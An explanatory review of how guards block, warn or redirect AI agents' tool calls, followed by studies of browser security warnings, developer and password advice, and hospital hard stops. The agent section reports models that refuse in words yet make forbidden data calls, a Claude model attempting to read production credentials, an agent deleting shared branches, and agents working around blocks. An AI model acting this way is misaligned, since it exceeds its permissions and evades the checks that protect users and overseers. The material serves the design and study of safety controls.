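# Redirecting rather than refusing: blocks, warnings and safer substitutes for AI agents

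## Blocking, warning and redirecting an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. It can run commands, edit files, query a database or send email without a person directing each step. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a reader can ignore, an agent's bad command takes effect as soon as it runs, so developers put checks between the model and its tools.

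When a check finds an agent's action unsafe, it can block the action. It can instead warn the agent or the user about the risk and let them go ahead, or redirect the agent towards a less risky way of doing the same job. These responses differ in how much harm they prevent and how much useful work they stop.

### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer writes a list of tools that specifies each tool's name and the form its inputs must take, and the host program sends this list to the model with the user's request. The model replies with ordinary text or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for example, a command-line tool and the command to run). The host program runs the call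 and adds the output to the conversation as text. The model then reads the updated conversation and proposes the next step. The loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

The host program can decide what to do with a tool call after the agent proposes it and before it runs. A guard is any check, by fixed rules or by another model, that judges the call at that point. Some tools, including web search, are an exception because they run on Anthropic's own servers. The developer's program usually learns of these calls only after they have finished, which is too late for a guard in that program to intervene.

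Guards can also act earlier or later in the loop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven points where a guard can act: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, writes the arguments, commits the action or receives the output, and when the system writes its audit record. *MENTOR* (2026) checks tool calls against a written manual. One version acts while the model is still writing the call, shifting the probabilities of the next fragment of text away from unsafe tool names and arguments. Later in the loop, a check on a tool's output can catch prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But a check that comes after an action can only repair its effects. Tallam's design includes a rollback, but it can only reverse steps that have an inverse, and sending an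 email does not.

### A refusal is not a block

A model can also refuse a request itself, as a result of its training, and the refusal normally appears as a sentence in its reply. Some models are now trained to give as much help as safety allows, which is known as safe completion. The host program enforces a block from outside the model, whatever the model has written. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals separately from replies that an outside classifier cuts off midway.

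The difference matters in practice for an agent, because a model can refuse in words and act anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six commercial and open models requests for forbidden data in settings such as pharmacy, finance and law, with mock tools that could fetch it. Even when the instructions told the models to check authorisation before every call, there were 219 runs in which the model made the forbidden call and then refused in its final text. With instructions that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (since superseded) made the forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes the same sequence in models that look up documents, which issue the call before they write the refusal.

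In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that five open models had refused in plain chat and posed them again with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these requests now led to an unsafe tool call. The wording may explain some of this, since the versions with tools named the tool to use and the chat versions did not. Cartagena and Teixeira tested for this by leaving the tool names out of half their prompts, and the change made no significant difference for five of their six models.

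They also tested the models with a guard on and off. When the guard enforced its rules, less personal data reached the models' replies. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. The models tried the forbidden calls about as often with the guard as without it, although the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. In one run, a Claude model identified the request as a manipulation and decided not to go along with it, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The guard blocked the reads, which would otherwise have gone through.

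### One request, three interventions

An incident from Anthropic's internal log helps to compare the three interventions. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project in branches, some on their own machines and others on a server the team shares. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a guard for the company's coding agent, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Nobody had attacked the system, and the agent was trying to help. But the deletion was irreversible, and the user's vague request may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

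A **block** stops the delete command from running. In place of the command's output, the agent receives a denial, such as a message that it may not delete branches on the shared server. The team's branches survive, but so do the user's old branches, unless the agent thinks of another way to clean them up. The agent may also look for another way to delete the team's branches. Reaching the blocked result by a different route, or switching the safeguard off, is called a workaround.

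With a **warning**, the agent learns that the branches sit on a shared server and that colleagues may still need them. It can then reconsider, ask the user, or delete them anyway. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a working system that uses warnings, aimed more at wasted effort than at danger. When an agent has made, say, 14 exploratory steps in a row without progress, the system adds a note to the conversation advising it to stop and try something else. The note adds 50 to 100 tokens (fragments of text) and doesn't block any action. A guard can also issue warnings. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a guard returns one of four verdicts, allow, warn, block or review, and an action with the verdict "warn" runs just as an allowed one does.

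In a **redirection**, the guard proposes a safer substitute, a specific action that serves the legitimate goal with less risk. Here the guard could cancel the deletion and propose that the agent either delete only local branches whose changes are already in the main version or first show the user a list of candidates. When the simpler form of *MENTOR* blocks a call, it sends the agent the rule that the call broke and a suggested tool call.

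The hard part of redirection is finding a substitute that still does the job. Yang's guard has 37 substitution rules. One replaces a command that lets every user of a machine alter a folder with one that lets only the folder's owner alter it. That change is usually sound, but it fails if the task was to let a second program write there. In the branch example, the right substitute depends on what "old" meant and whose branches the user had in mind, which is what the agent got wrong. Anthropic's denial messages avoid this problem by telling the agent to find a safer path without bypassing the block, and leaving it to work out what that path is. Such a message falls between a block and a redirection.

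### How real systems mix them

Software for building agents rarely offers blocking, warning and redirecting as separate products. Strands Agents, a toolkit described in AWS's *Strands Agents and the Model-Driven Approach*, lets developers write guards that return one of five decisions. Strands Agents' *Interventions* explains what each decision does, and the middle column of the table below applies them to the branch deletion.

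| Decision | What happens to the deletion | Nearest intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The command runs unchanged | None |
| Deny | The toolkit cancels the command and shows the model the reason | Block |
| Guide | The toolkit cancels the command and gives the model feedback for another try | Redirection, if the feedback names a substitute |
| Confirm | The agent pauses until a person approves or rejects the command | A block until the person answers |
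| Transform | The guard rewrites the command, for example to cover local branches only, and the new version runs | Redirection without the agent's cooperation |

Before a tool call, deny and guide both cancel the action and give the model a message. A denial redirects the agent if its reason mentions a good alternative, and guidance that only describes the problem is in effect a block. The two differ in how the toolkit combines several guards. After one denial, the toolkit skips the remaining guards, but when guards return guidance, it runs them all and combines their guidance into a single message.

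The effect of a decision also depends on when it is made. Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.actions* specifies that guidance given before the model is called cancels nothing and is only added to the conversation, so the same decision that redirects the agent at one point in the loop warns it at another. Guidance given after the model has replied discards the reply and makes the model try again. The toolkit sets no limit on these retries, so if a developer forgets to add one, the guard can keep rejecting the agent's replies indefinitely.

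Developers must also decide what happens when the guard itself breaks. In Strands, the whole run fails by default. Developers can choose to allow or deny the action instead, and the manual recommends denying it when the guard matters to security.

Claude Code, the coding agent behind the branch incident, has a similar set of options. Its users can attach small programs called hooks that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, defer it or rewrite its input. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial takes precedence. Claude Code also has a separate check for prompt injection. When a web page or file looks like an attempt, the check adds a warning to the conversation before the agent reads the content.

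Tallam argues for an even larger set of responses. One of them, "narrow", would let the agent continue with fewer permissions. The clean-up would go on, but the agent could not delete anything on the server. Tallam has tested the component that makes the decisions, but not yet the full design on a live agent.

### Counting the harm that remains

None of these interventions catches everything, and a simple sum helps to show where harm gets through. It is bookkeeping made for this text and does not come from the research literature. Let *p* be the share of an agent's actions that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the intervention stops, and *w* the share of stopped actions whose harm arrives anyway by another route. The share of all actions that end in harm is then

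harm = *p*[(1 − *d*) + *d*·*w*]

The first term in the brackets covers unsafe actions that nothing stopped, and the second covers workarounds. Suppose that 1% of actions are unsafe and that the agent later completes 10% of stopped actions by another route (both figures are invented). For *d*, take 83%, since Anthropic's guard missed 17% of a small set of 52 real unsafe actions. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are unsafe, of which the guard misses 17 and stops 83. The agent later completes about 8 of the stopped actions by another route, so there are roughly 25 harmful actions, or 0.25%, compared with 100 without a guard.

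People also turn guards off. If a share *b* of sessions runs without one, and those sessions are no riskier than the rest, then

harm = *b*·*p* + (1 − *b*)·*p*[(1 − *d*) + *d*·*w*]

With *b* at 25%, harm rises to about 0.44%. On these numbers, a perfect detector would still leave 0.33%, while getting every user to keep the existing guard on would bring harm back to 0.25%. Which change helps more depends on the inputs, and the calculation treats every unsafe action as equally bad, even though some, such as destroying a month's work on a shared branch, are worse than others.

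The three interventions affect the sum differently. A block relies on *d* and is exposed to *w*. A warning counts as stopping an action only if the agent gives that action up. If a guard detects 83% of unsafe actions but the agent ignores half the warnings, *d* is about 42%, and harm with the guard always on is 0.63%. A redirection is meant to lower *w*, because an agent with an acceptable way to finish its task has less reason to look for a forbidden one. If the substitute is also harmful, that harm counts towards *w*.

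The formula does not include lost useful work, which needs its own count. A guard that blocked every action would score zero harm and leave the agent useless. Work is lost when a guard blocks a safe action by mistake, and when a task stays unfinished after a correct block. This loss can be hard to see in safety figures. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

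A guard does not always reduce the useful work an agent does. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies tasks in which a forbidden change silently corrupts a database and makes the rest of the job impossible. It finds that blocking the change can raise the share of tasks the agent completes.

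## How people respond to browser security warnings

The calculation above assumed that an agent ignores half of its warnings. That figure was invented, but real figures exist for people. Web browsers show millions of security warnings, and since 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere have published counts of how many people click past them.

Most of these counts concern three kinds of warning. A malware warning appears when a site may infect the visitor's computer, and a phishing warning appears when a site imitates a trusted one to steal passwords. Chrome and Firefox base both of these warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, which is rarely wrong.

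Certificate warnings are less reliable. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document usually issued by a trusted organisation, and the browser checks it when setting up an encrypted connection. If the check fails, somebody on the network may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set up the server badly. The browser usually cannot tell an attack from a mistake. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss to proceed. Some studies instead report adherence, the share that people heed.

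### A count of 25 million warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that people pay little attention to browser security warnings. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 participants clicked straight through a certificate warning. In a 2009 study, between 55% and 100% did so, depending on the browser and the site. When a third team repeated the 2009 experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) reviewed this work and then measured what people did on their own computers.

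Their data came from telemetry, the usage statistics that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees. They counted 25,405,944 warnings, most of them in May and June 2013, with these click-through rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Only Chrome's certificate warning fit the laboratory finding that most people ignore warnings. The rate for Firefox's certificate warning is less reliable than Chrome's because it is based on 10,976 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome, and all of the Firefox data came from people using pre-release versions.

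Part of the difference in malware rates may come from how the browsers treated a page with one bad element, such as an advertisement from a listed site. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox left out the bad element and loaded the rest. Chrome's users therefore saw more warnings about sites they already trusted, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that these users disbelieved the warnings.

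People decided quickly. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People pressed the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. They did pay some attention to the text, though. Chrome's warning described the specific fault in its main paragraph, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an issuer that the browser did not recognise. Firefox described the fault in a second dialog, and the type of fault made little difference to click-through.

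Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise.

### Why Chrome's certificate warning did worse

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues looked for the cause of the 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox. For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned a small share of its users to one of six experimental certificate warnings or to the ordinary one. The researchers recorded 130,754 warnings. Three of the six experimental warnings added a picture to Chrome's design, and the other three copied Firefox's design with small variations.

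Adding pictures to the warning had almost no effect on how many people clicked through it. Psychologists had found that people behave more responsibly near images of watching eyes, so the team tried a staring policeman and a staring criminal, with a traffic light for comparison. Click-through rates stayed between 66.5% and 68.9%, against 67.9% for the ordinary warning. A copy of Firefox's warning lowered the rate to 56.1%. Removing the human figure from that copy, or restyling it in Google's colours, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. The extra click that Firefox's design required also had little effect, since 98% of people who took the first step also took the second. The remaining possible explanations for the lower rate are the wording, the layout and the default button.

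The copied design narrowed the gap by 12 points. The real Firefox warning also ended in a pop-up dialog, where about 15% of people turned back, and the team estimated that the dialog could account for another 8 points. If so, design would explain between a third and a half of the gap.

Some of the remaining difference may come from which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let people bypass certificate errors on certain important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, so its click-through rate left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could have raised Chrome's rate by up to 15 percentage points.

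### Clearer words or a more prominent safe choice

Google redesigned its browser's SSL warning in 2014, and *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the work. The team wanted people to understand the warning or, if they didn't, to heed it anyway.

The old text referred to certificates and security credentials and required an eleventh-grade reading level. The new text dropped the jargon and, under the title "Your connection is not private", told people that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The new layout had a bright blue button that led back to safety, and the grey link to continue appeared only after people clicked "Advanced".

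The team tested understanding with 7,537 short survey responses. One question asked what might happen if you ignored the warning while checking your email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7% answered correctly. With the new text, 49.2% did, about the same as guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see if you ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% chose bank statements, and most chose an answer that also included the documents on their own computer.

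To separate the words from the layout, the researchers showed different combinations to users of pre-release Chrome, with between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings in each group:

| Text | Layout | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new words alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. Adding the new layout raised it by another 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Each of those figures is based on more than 20 million warnings. The release allowed only a before-and-after comparison, but the rise was close to the one in the randomised test.

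Clear words might still help once the layout has caught people's attention. No group saw the old words in the new layout, so this wasn't tested. The group that saw the new words in the old layout also had a slightly larger button for proceeding, which could have hidden a small benefit from the new words.

The layout both promoted the safe choice and made the unsafe one harder to find. An extra click had little effect in the earlier experiment, but the first button there read "I Understand the Risks", which made it clear that people could continue. "Advanced" is less clear, so some people may have thought they could not proceed, and for them the warning would have worked as a block. Felt and colleagues worried about this and monitored Chrome's help centre. They saw no complaints from people who could not find the link, although anyone who switched to another browser would have had no reason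 to complain.

### Familiar sites

What people already believe about a site also affects whether they heed a warning about it. The daily click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 10% and 27% in October 2013, and Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues investigated why in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014). They checked 3,875,758 malware warnings from early 2014 to see whether each site was already in the user's browsing history. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones.

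The researchers expected the overall rate at which people ignored warnings to rise on days when more of the warnings concerned familiar sites, but it did not. The daily rate stayed between 9% and 17% for new sites but ranged from 16% to 54% for familiar ones, so something besides familiarity was affecting how people judged sites they knew. News reports may have been one factor. In February 2013, when a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News, several outlets advised people to heed them, and the overall rate fell from 15% to 8%.

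The team also surveyed about 1,400 online workers, who looked at screenshots and said what they would do. In the basic version, 37% said they would proceed to YouTube despite a malware warning, compared with 3% for an unknown blog. One participant wrote of YouTube, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error." Many did not seem to realise that attackers can compromise a reputable site. It made little difference whether the link came from a friend or from a dubious song-lyrics site.

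Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people would really click through, but the contrast between the two sites fits the field data. Trusting a familiar site is also reasonable, up to a point, because a site that has been safe many times probably still is, and the person has no easy way to see when that has changed. More information did not help much here either. Participants who opened the pages explaining the warning said they would proceed about as often as the rest, and some found those pages too long or too general.

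### What the click counts leave out

Chrome's telemetry does not include site addresses or show which certificate warnings came from real attacks. Somebody who dismisses a warning on a colleague's badly configured server may be making a sensible choice, but the telemetry counts that click the same way as one that lets an attacker in. In an invented example, if 10 out of 1,000 warnings signal a real attack and people click through 300, those 300 could include all ten attacks or none of them. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether people heeded warnings more or less often during real attacks.

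This matters less for malware and phishing warnings. Google's list is so rarely wrong that nearly everyone who clicks through is taking a real risk, though not all of them will come to harm.

The counts also leave out what people do after they turn back. They may give up, find the same thing on a safer site, or open the original page in another browser. In the survey by Almuhimedi and colleagues, one participant planned to "close the tab and check the URL in firefox". If the second browser loads the page, the warning has not prevented the visit. Such a visit is a workaround and counts towards *w* in the earlier formula, but nobody has measured *w* here. Chrome's designers let people click through malware warnings because they feared that a complete block would push people to another browser or lead them to switch the protection off.

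### False alarms and stored decisions

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the false alarm effect: each false alarm makes people less inclined to believe the next one. Weinberger and Felt's *A Week to Remember* (2016) collects evidence of this effect in computer security, including an earlier study of PDF download warnings in which 55 of 120 participants gave desensitisation as a reason for ignoring the warnings. Certificate warnings are especially prone to the effect because so many of them are false.

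One remedy is to stop repeating a warning that a person has already dismissed. Chrome used to store the decision only until the browser closed, so someone who relied on a badly configured site might see the same warning every day. Storing it permanently would end the repetition, but a person who had mistaken a real attack for a false alarm would stay exposed. Weinberger and Felt tested storage periods from one day to three months in an experiment with 1,614,542 warnings.

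Adherence was 56% under the old policy, 70% when Chrome stored the decision for a week, and 75% when Chrome stored it for three months. The researchers also tracked a "regret rate", which is how often people who had dismissed a warning heeded the same warning after the stored decision expired. Heeding it the second time may mean that they had come to see the first choice as a mistake. The regret rate was 16% under the old policy, 21% at one week, and 26% at three months. Google chose one week as a compromise. After the change reached ordinary users in September 2015, adherence was 71.8% and the regret rate was 18.2%, across 9.3 million warnings.

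Some of that improvement comes from showing fewer repeat warnings. A person might meet certificate errors on two sites, leave the first, and visit the second nine times. If the browser warns on every visit, the person clicks through nine of ten warnings, or 90%. If it stores the decision to proceed, the same behavior produces one click-through in two warnings, or 50%. Akhawe and Felt had used this example to explain part of Firefox's lower click-through rate, since Firefox stored such decisions permanently by default.

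So the rise from 56% to 70% shows that many of the old warnings were repeats that people were going to dismiss anyway, not that more people avoided risky sites. Weinberger and Felt hoped that removing these repeats would gradually restore trust in the remaining warnings. That is plausible, but their experiment could not separate a gain in trust from the change in what Chrome counted.

### Habituation

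People can also stop noticing a warning that is always right, because habituation, the fading of a response to something a person meets repeatedly, does not depend on a loss of trust. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation over time, using brain imaging with eye tracking and a separate three-week experiment in everyday conditions. In the three-week experiment, participants' adherence to permission warnings fell substantially. Adherence fell much more slowly among other participants, who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and it was still high at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, BYU Marriott School of Business, reports that the varied designs led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

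The same group had already found in a five-day brain-imaging study that the effect persists across a working week (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, found that people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings, even when they could consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look different from notifications, or having people respond to them in a different way, reduced this effect.

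Habituation may not explain much of how people respond to browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. People gave many different reasons for heeding or dismissing them, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated.

How often people see warnings could explain why these results differ. Most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month, which gave them little chance to grow used to them, and adherence to the redesigned warning hardly changed in the months after its release. Akhawe and Felt did report one sign of fatigue, with people dismissing the most common certificate error more often and faster than rarer ones. But they compared different errors and did not follow the same people over time. The most common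 error, an unrecognised issuer, tends to appear on every visit to an affected site, so regular visitors may simply have learned to expect it. The laboratory findings are probably a better guide to messages that arrive many times a day, as approval prompts for AI agents can.

### Browser warnings in 2026

Encryption has spread since these studies. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome used an encrypted connection in 2015. The share reached 95% to 99% by about 2020 and has stayed roughly there. Unencrypted sites are now rare enough for Chrome to interrupt people over them, and since October 2026 it has by default asked all users for permission before connecting to a public site without encryption.

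Chrome previously marked unencrypted sites with a small "Not Secure" label in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that people can overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. It also never appears when an unencrypted page immediately redirects the visitor, even though an attacker could interfere at that moment. The new warning appears before Chrome connects, when the person can still prevent the exposure.

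Google has tried to keep the new warning rare, in line with the research on false alarms. Chrome doesn't show it for addresses on private networks, such as a home router's settings page, where encryption is hard to set up and attacks are less likely. Chrome also stores the user's approval of a site and warns again only after at least two weeks without a visit. In Google's early rollout figures, nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

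These figures measure how often the warning appears and do not include a click-through rate, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier findings about whether people heed warnings. For certificate warnings, the 2015 count of 9.3 million appears to be the newest of its size, but it is more than a decade old, and the mix of sites that trigger such warnings has probably changed as encryption has become normal.

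The new prompt does not change certificate warnings, according to Chromium's *ask before http adoption guide*. These warnings may soon become more common for a while. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificates that depend on one type of issuer's key, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Any site that has not replaced an affected certificate by then will trigger a full-page warning. Many of the people who see it could be regular visitors to a site that nobody is attacking, and they will have little reason to believe the warning.

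## Hard stops and safer options offered to people

A browser warning about a dangerous site usually lets people either continue or give up. Those who give up are safe, but they haven't done what they came to do. For programmers and people choosing passwords, a safer version of what they want usually exists, and software can suggest it. In some cases, hospitals have instead programmed their computers to block a doctor's order outright.

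### Safer code for programmers

Many security flaws come from programmers who use an encryption library incorrectly. The code appears to work, so they have no reason to look for a mistake. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested a modified version of PyCrypto, a popular Python encryption library, that printed a warning whenever a program used certain weak methods. The warning included the faulty line, the risk, a replacement line of code, and instructions for turning the warning off.

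The team randomly assigned developers to the modified library or the ordinary one and asked them to write short programs to encrypt some text and to create and store a key. Fifty-three developers gave usable results. Of the 11 solutions that triggered the warning, developers fixed eight. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions contained comparable mistakes, and only one ended up secure.

The difference is large, but the comparison group saw no warning at all, so the experiment can't show how much the replacement code added to a plain warning. Developers adopted that code in three of the eight fixes. In the other five they used the recommended algorithm in a different secure mode, and two of these developers seem to have tried the suggested code without getting it to run. This suggests that for most of the fixes, it was enough to know what was wrong and what kind of method to use instead.

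The conditions also favoured the warning. It appeared only after the code worked, so developers did not have to choose between fixing the problem and finishing the task. The developers were unpaid volunteers, and the instructions told them that the app's users might have their devices hacked. Even so, the warning covered only half of the insecure solutions written with the modified library.

Programmers also copy code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where many of the encryption examples are insecure. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (*Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, 2019) trained a neural network to tell the secure examples from the insecure ones and used it to modify the site. Insecure code carried a warning and links to safer examples, while recommended code appeared in a green box with a check mark. If someone copied insecure code, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder.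 For 99% of the insecure examples, the network identified a secure one on the site that served the same purpose.

In a laboratory test, 16 participants used the modified site and 11 used the unmodified one. Most were students, and they had an hour for five programming tasks. When the task was to create an encryption key, 84.6% of solutions from the modified-site group were secure, compared with 40% from the other group. When it was to make a program accept only one particular server's certificate, the figures were 76.9% and 33.3%. The other three tasks showed no significant improvement.

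The links to safer examples contributed little. Participants clicked on them 22 times, copied code from the linked pages eight times, and pasted it into their work four times. The warnings did not stop people from copying insecure code either, since the ratio of insecure to secure copying was the same in both groups. The groups differed afterwards, when people using the modified site tended to discard the insecure code and paste something secure. Fischer and colleagues attribute this mostly to the reminder, but they changed several things at once, and the green boxes may also have helped people recognise good code they had found themselves.

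The test also shows how a substitute can fail. One task required an initialisation vector, a value that helps keep identical messages from looking the same once encrypted. Four participants wrote insecure code because the network had wrongly recommended the example they used. Others combined pieces of two correctly recommended examples into insecure code.

### Password advice and password rules

*Design and Evaluation of a Data-Driven Password Meter* (Ur, Alfieri and colleagues, 2017) had 4,509 participants, enough to test the parts of its meter's advice separately. A password meter estimates how hard a password would be to guess and usually shows the result as a coloured bar. This one could also point out specific weaknesses and suggest fixes, such as moving capital letters away from the start. People recruited online created a password for an imaginary important account, and most returned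 at least two days later to enter it again.

Some participants only had to use eight or more characters and avoid the most common passwords. Under this lax rule, a coloured bar led to stronger passwords than no feedback, and adding the text made them stronger still. Passwords created with the full meter were 44% stronger than those created with no feedback. The text worked about as well without the bar.

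Some versions of the meter also suggested a stronger password, such as "My123passwoRzd" in place of "Mypassword123". These suggestions had very little effect on password strength, and no more than 7% of participants in any version used one exactly as offered. One reason is that the suggestion appeared only when people chose to display their password, and only about a third remembered seeing one. Of those who did, 81.5% called it useful, often because it gave them ideas for their own changes. Others worried about forgetting an unfamiliar password or distrusted the source, including one who wrote, "I don't want a computer knowing my passwords."

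So most of the improvement came from the written advice, and the substitute added little. The advice gave people short instructions about their own password and left them to decide how to carry them out. They did not need a full explanation to follow it. Only 1% of participants clicked on any of the meter's "(Why?)" links, which explained how attackers exploit each weakness.

Ur and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which required at least 12 characters and three kinds of character. This rule is a hard stop because the site rejects any password that breaks it. It produced stronger passwords than the lax rule, but people found it more annoying and forgot their passwords more often. Among participants who tried to recall a new password from memory in the second session, 75.0% succeeded under the strict rule and 81.3% under the lax one.

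Good advice achieved much of the same gain without that loss. Adding the full meter to the lax rule closed more than half the gap in strength between passwords created under the lax and strict rules without feedback. The advice did not significantly affect whether people remembered their passwords, but it made choosing one slower and more annoying. It did not make passwords created under the strict rule significantly stronger. The passwords protected nothing of value, and people busy signing up for a service might pay less attention to the advice.

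In all three studies, most people improved their work without taking the exact substitute offered. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, by contrast, changed many people's choices by making the safe button more prominent. People in the three studies may have preferred to make their own version because code has to fit the rest of a program and people have to remember their passwords, whereas pressing a button requires nothing further.

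### A hard stop in hospital prescribing

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through a computer that warns them of dangerous combinations, but most of its alerts are easy to dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts are irrelevant to the patient, but accurate ones can also have a limited effect. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about anticoagulants, found that incomplete data caused false alerts in 6.6% of cases, yet clinicians changed the order after only 34% of alerts.

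Strom and colleagues (2010) tested something closer to a block in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. If a clinician in the intervention group ordered the two together, the computer displayed a message that it could not process the order. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, calls this a "nearly hard stop", because clinicians could still get past it, though doing so was deliberately made inconvenient. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either phone the pharmacist or state in the order that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia.

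The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to usual practice. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group.

Sources disagree about what usual practice the near-hard stop outperformed. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* describes it as a pop-up warning that clinicians could easily override. Penn Medicine describes it as an intervention by a pharmacist, and HealthExec explains that pharmacists phoned the prescribers. Penn Medicine's account is probably more accurate, since the trial took place in its own hospitals. If so, the trial compared the near-hard stop with a pharmacist's phone call, and some changes that clinicians made after a later call may have fallen outside the ten-minute limit.

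The hospital's ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The trial went ahead but ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the intervention group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None of them came to harm, but David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, judged that the delayed antibiotic was a greater risk to those patients than the interaction between the two drugs.

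Strom thought that the clinicians had probably become distracted while placing the order and never phoned the pharmacist. The main result could not reveal this problem because, at ten minutes, an order forgotten for several hours looks the same as one wisely dropped. About 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals also receive both drugs, in some cases for good reason. Strom recommended using hard stops very sparingly, for example when a clinician orders isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

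### Hard stops, soft stops and prefilled orders

Hard stops have a better record in later studies than that one trial might suggest. Powers and colleagues (2018), at Yale, reviewed 32 articles about alerts that block an action entirely or require a third party's approval. Most found an improvement in care, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

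Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the clinician continue after entering a reason. Three favoured the hard stop, including one on unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests, which found that it saved significantly more money. The fourth found no difference between hard and soft reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, though both worked better than no reminder. None of the studies compared how often patients suffered harm under the two kinds of alert, so the problem that ended Strom's trial remains largely unmeasured.

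Hospitals have also tried making the recommended option easier to choose. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reviews attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments. It includes 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, the menus from which clinicians pick their orders. Five of these had favourable results, compared with 12 of the 28 studies of alerts. These counts give no sign that changing the menu works better than showing an alert, though they do not measure the size of the effects.

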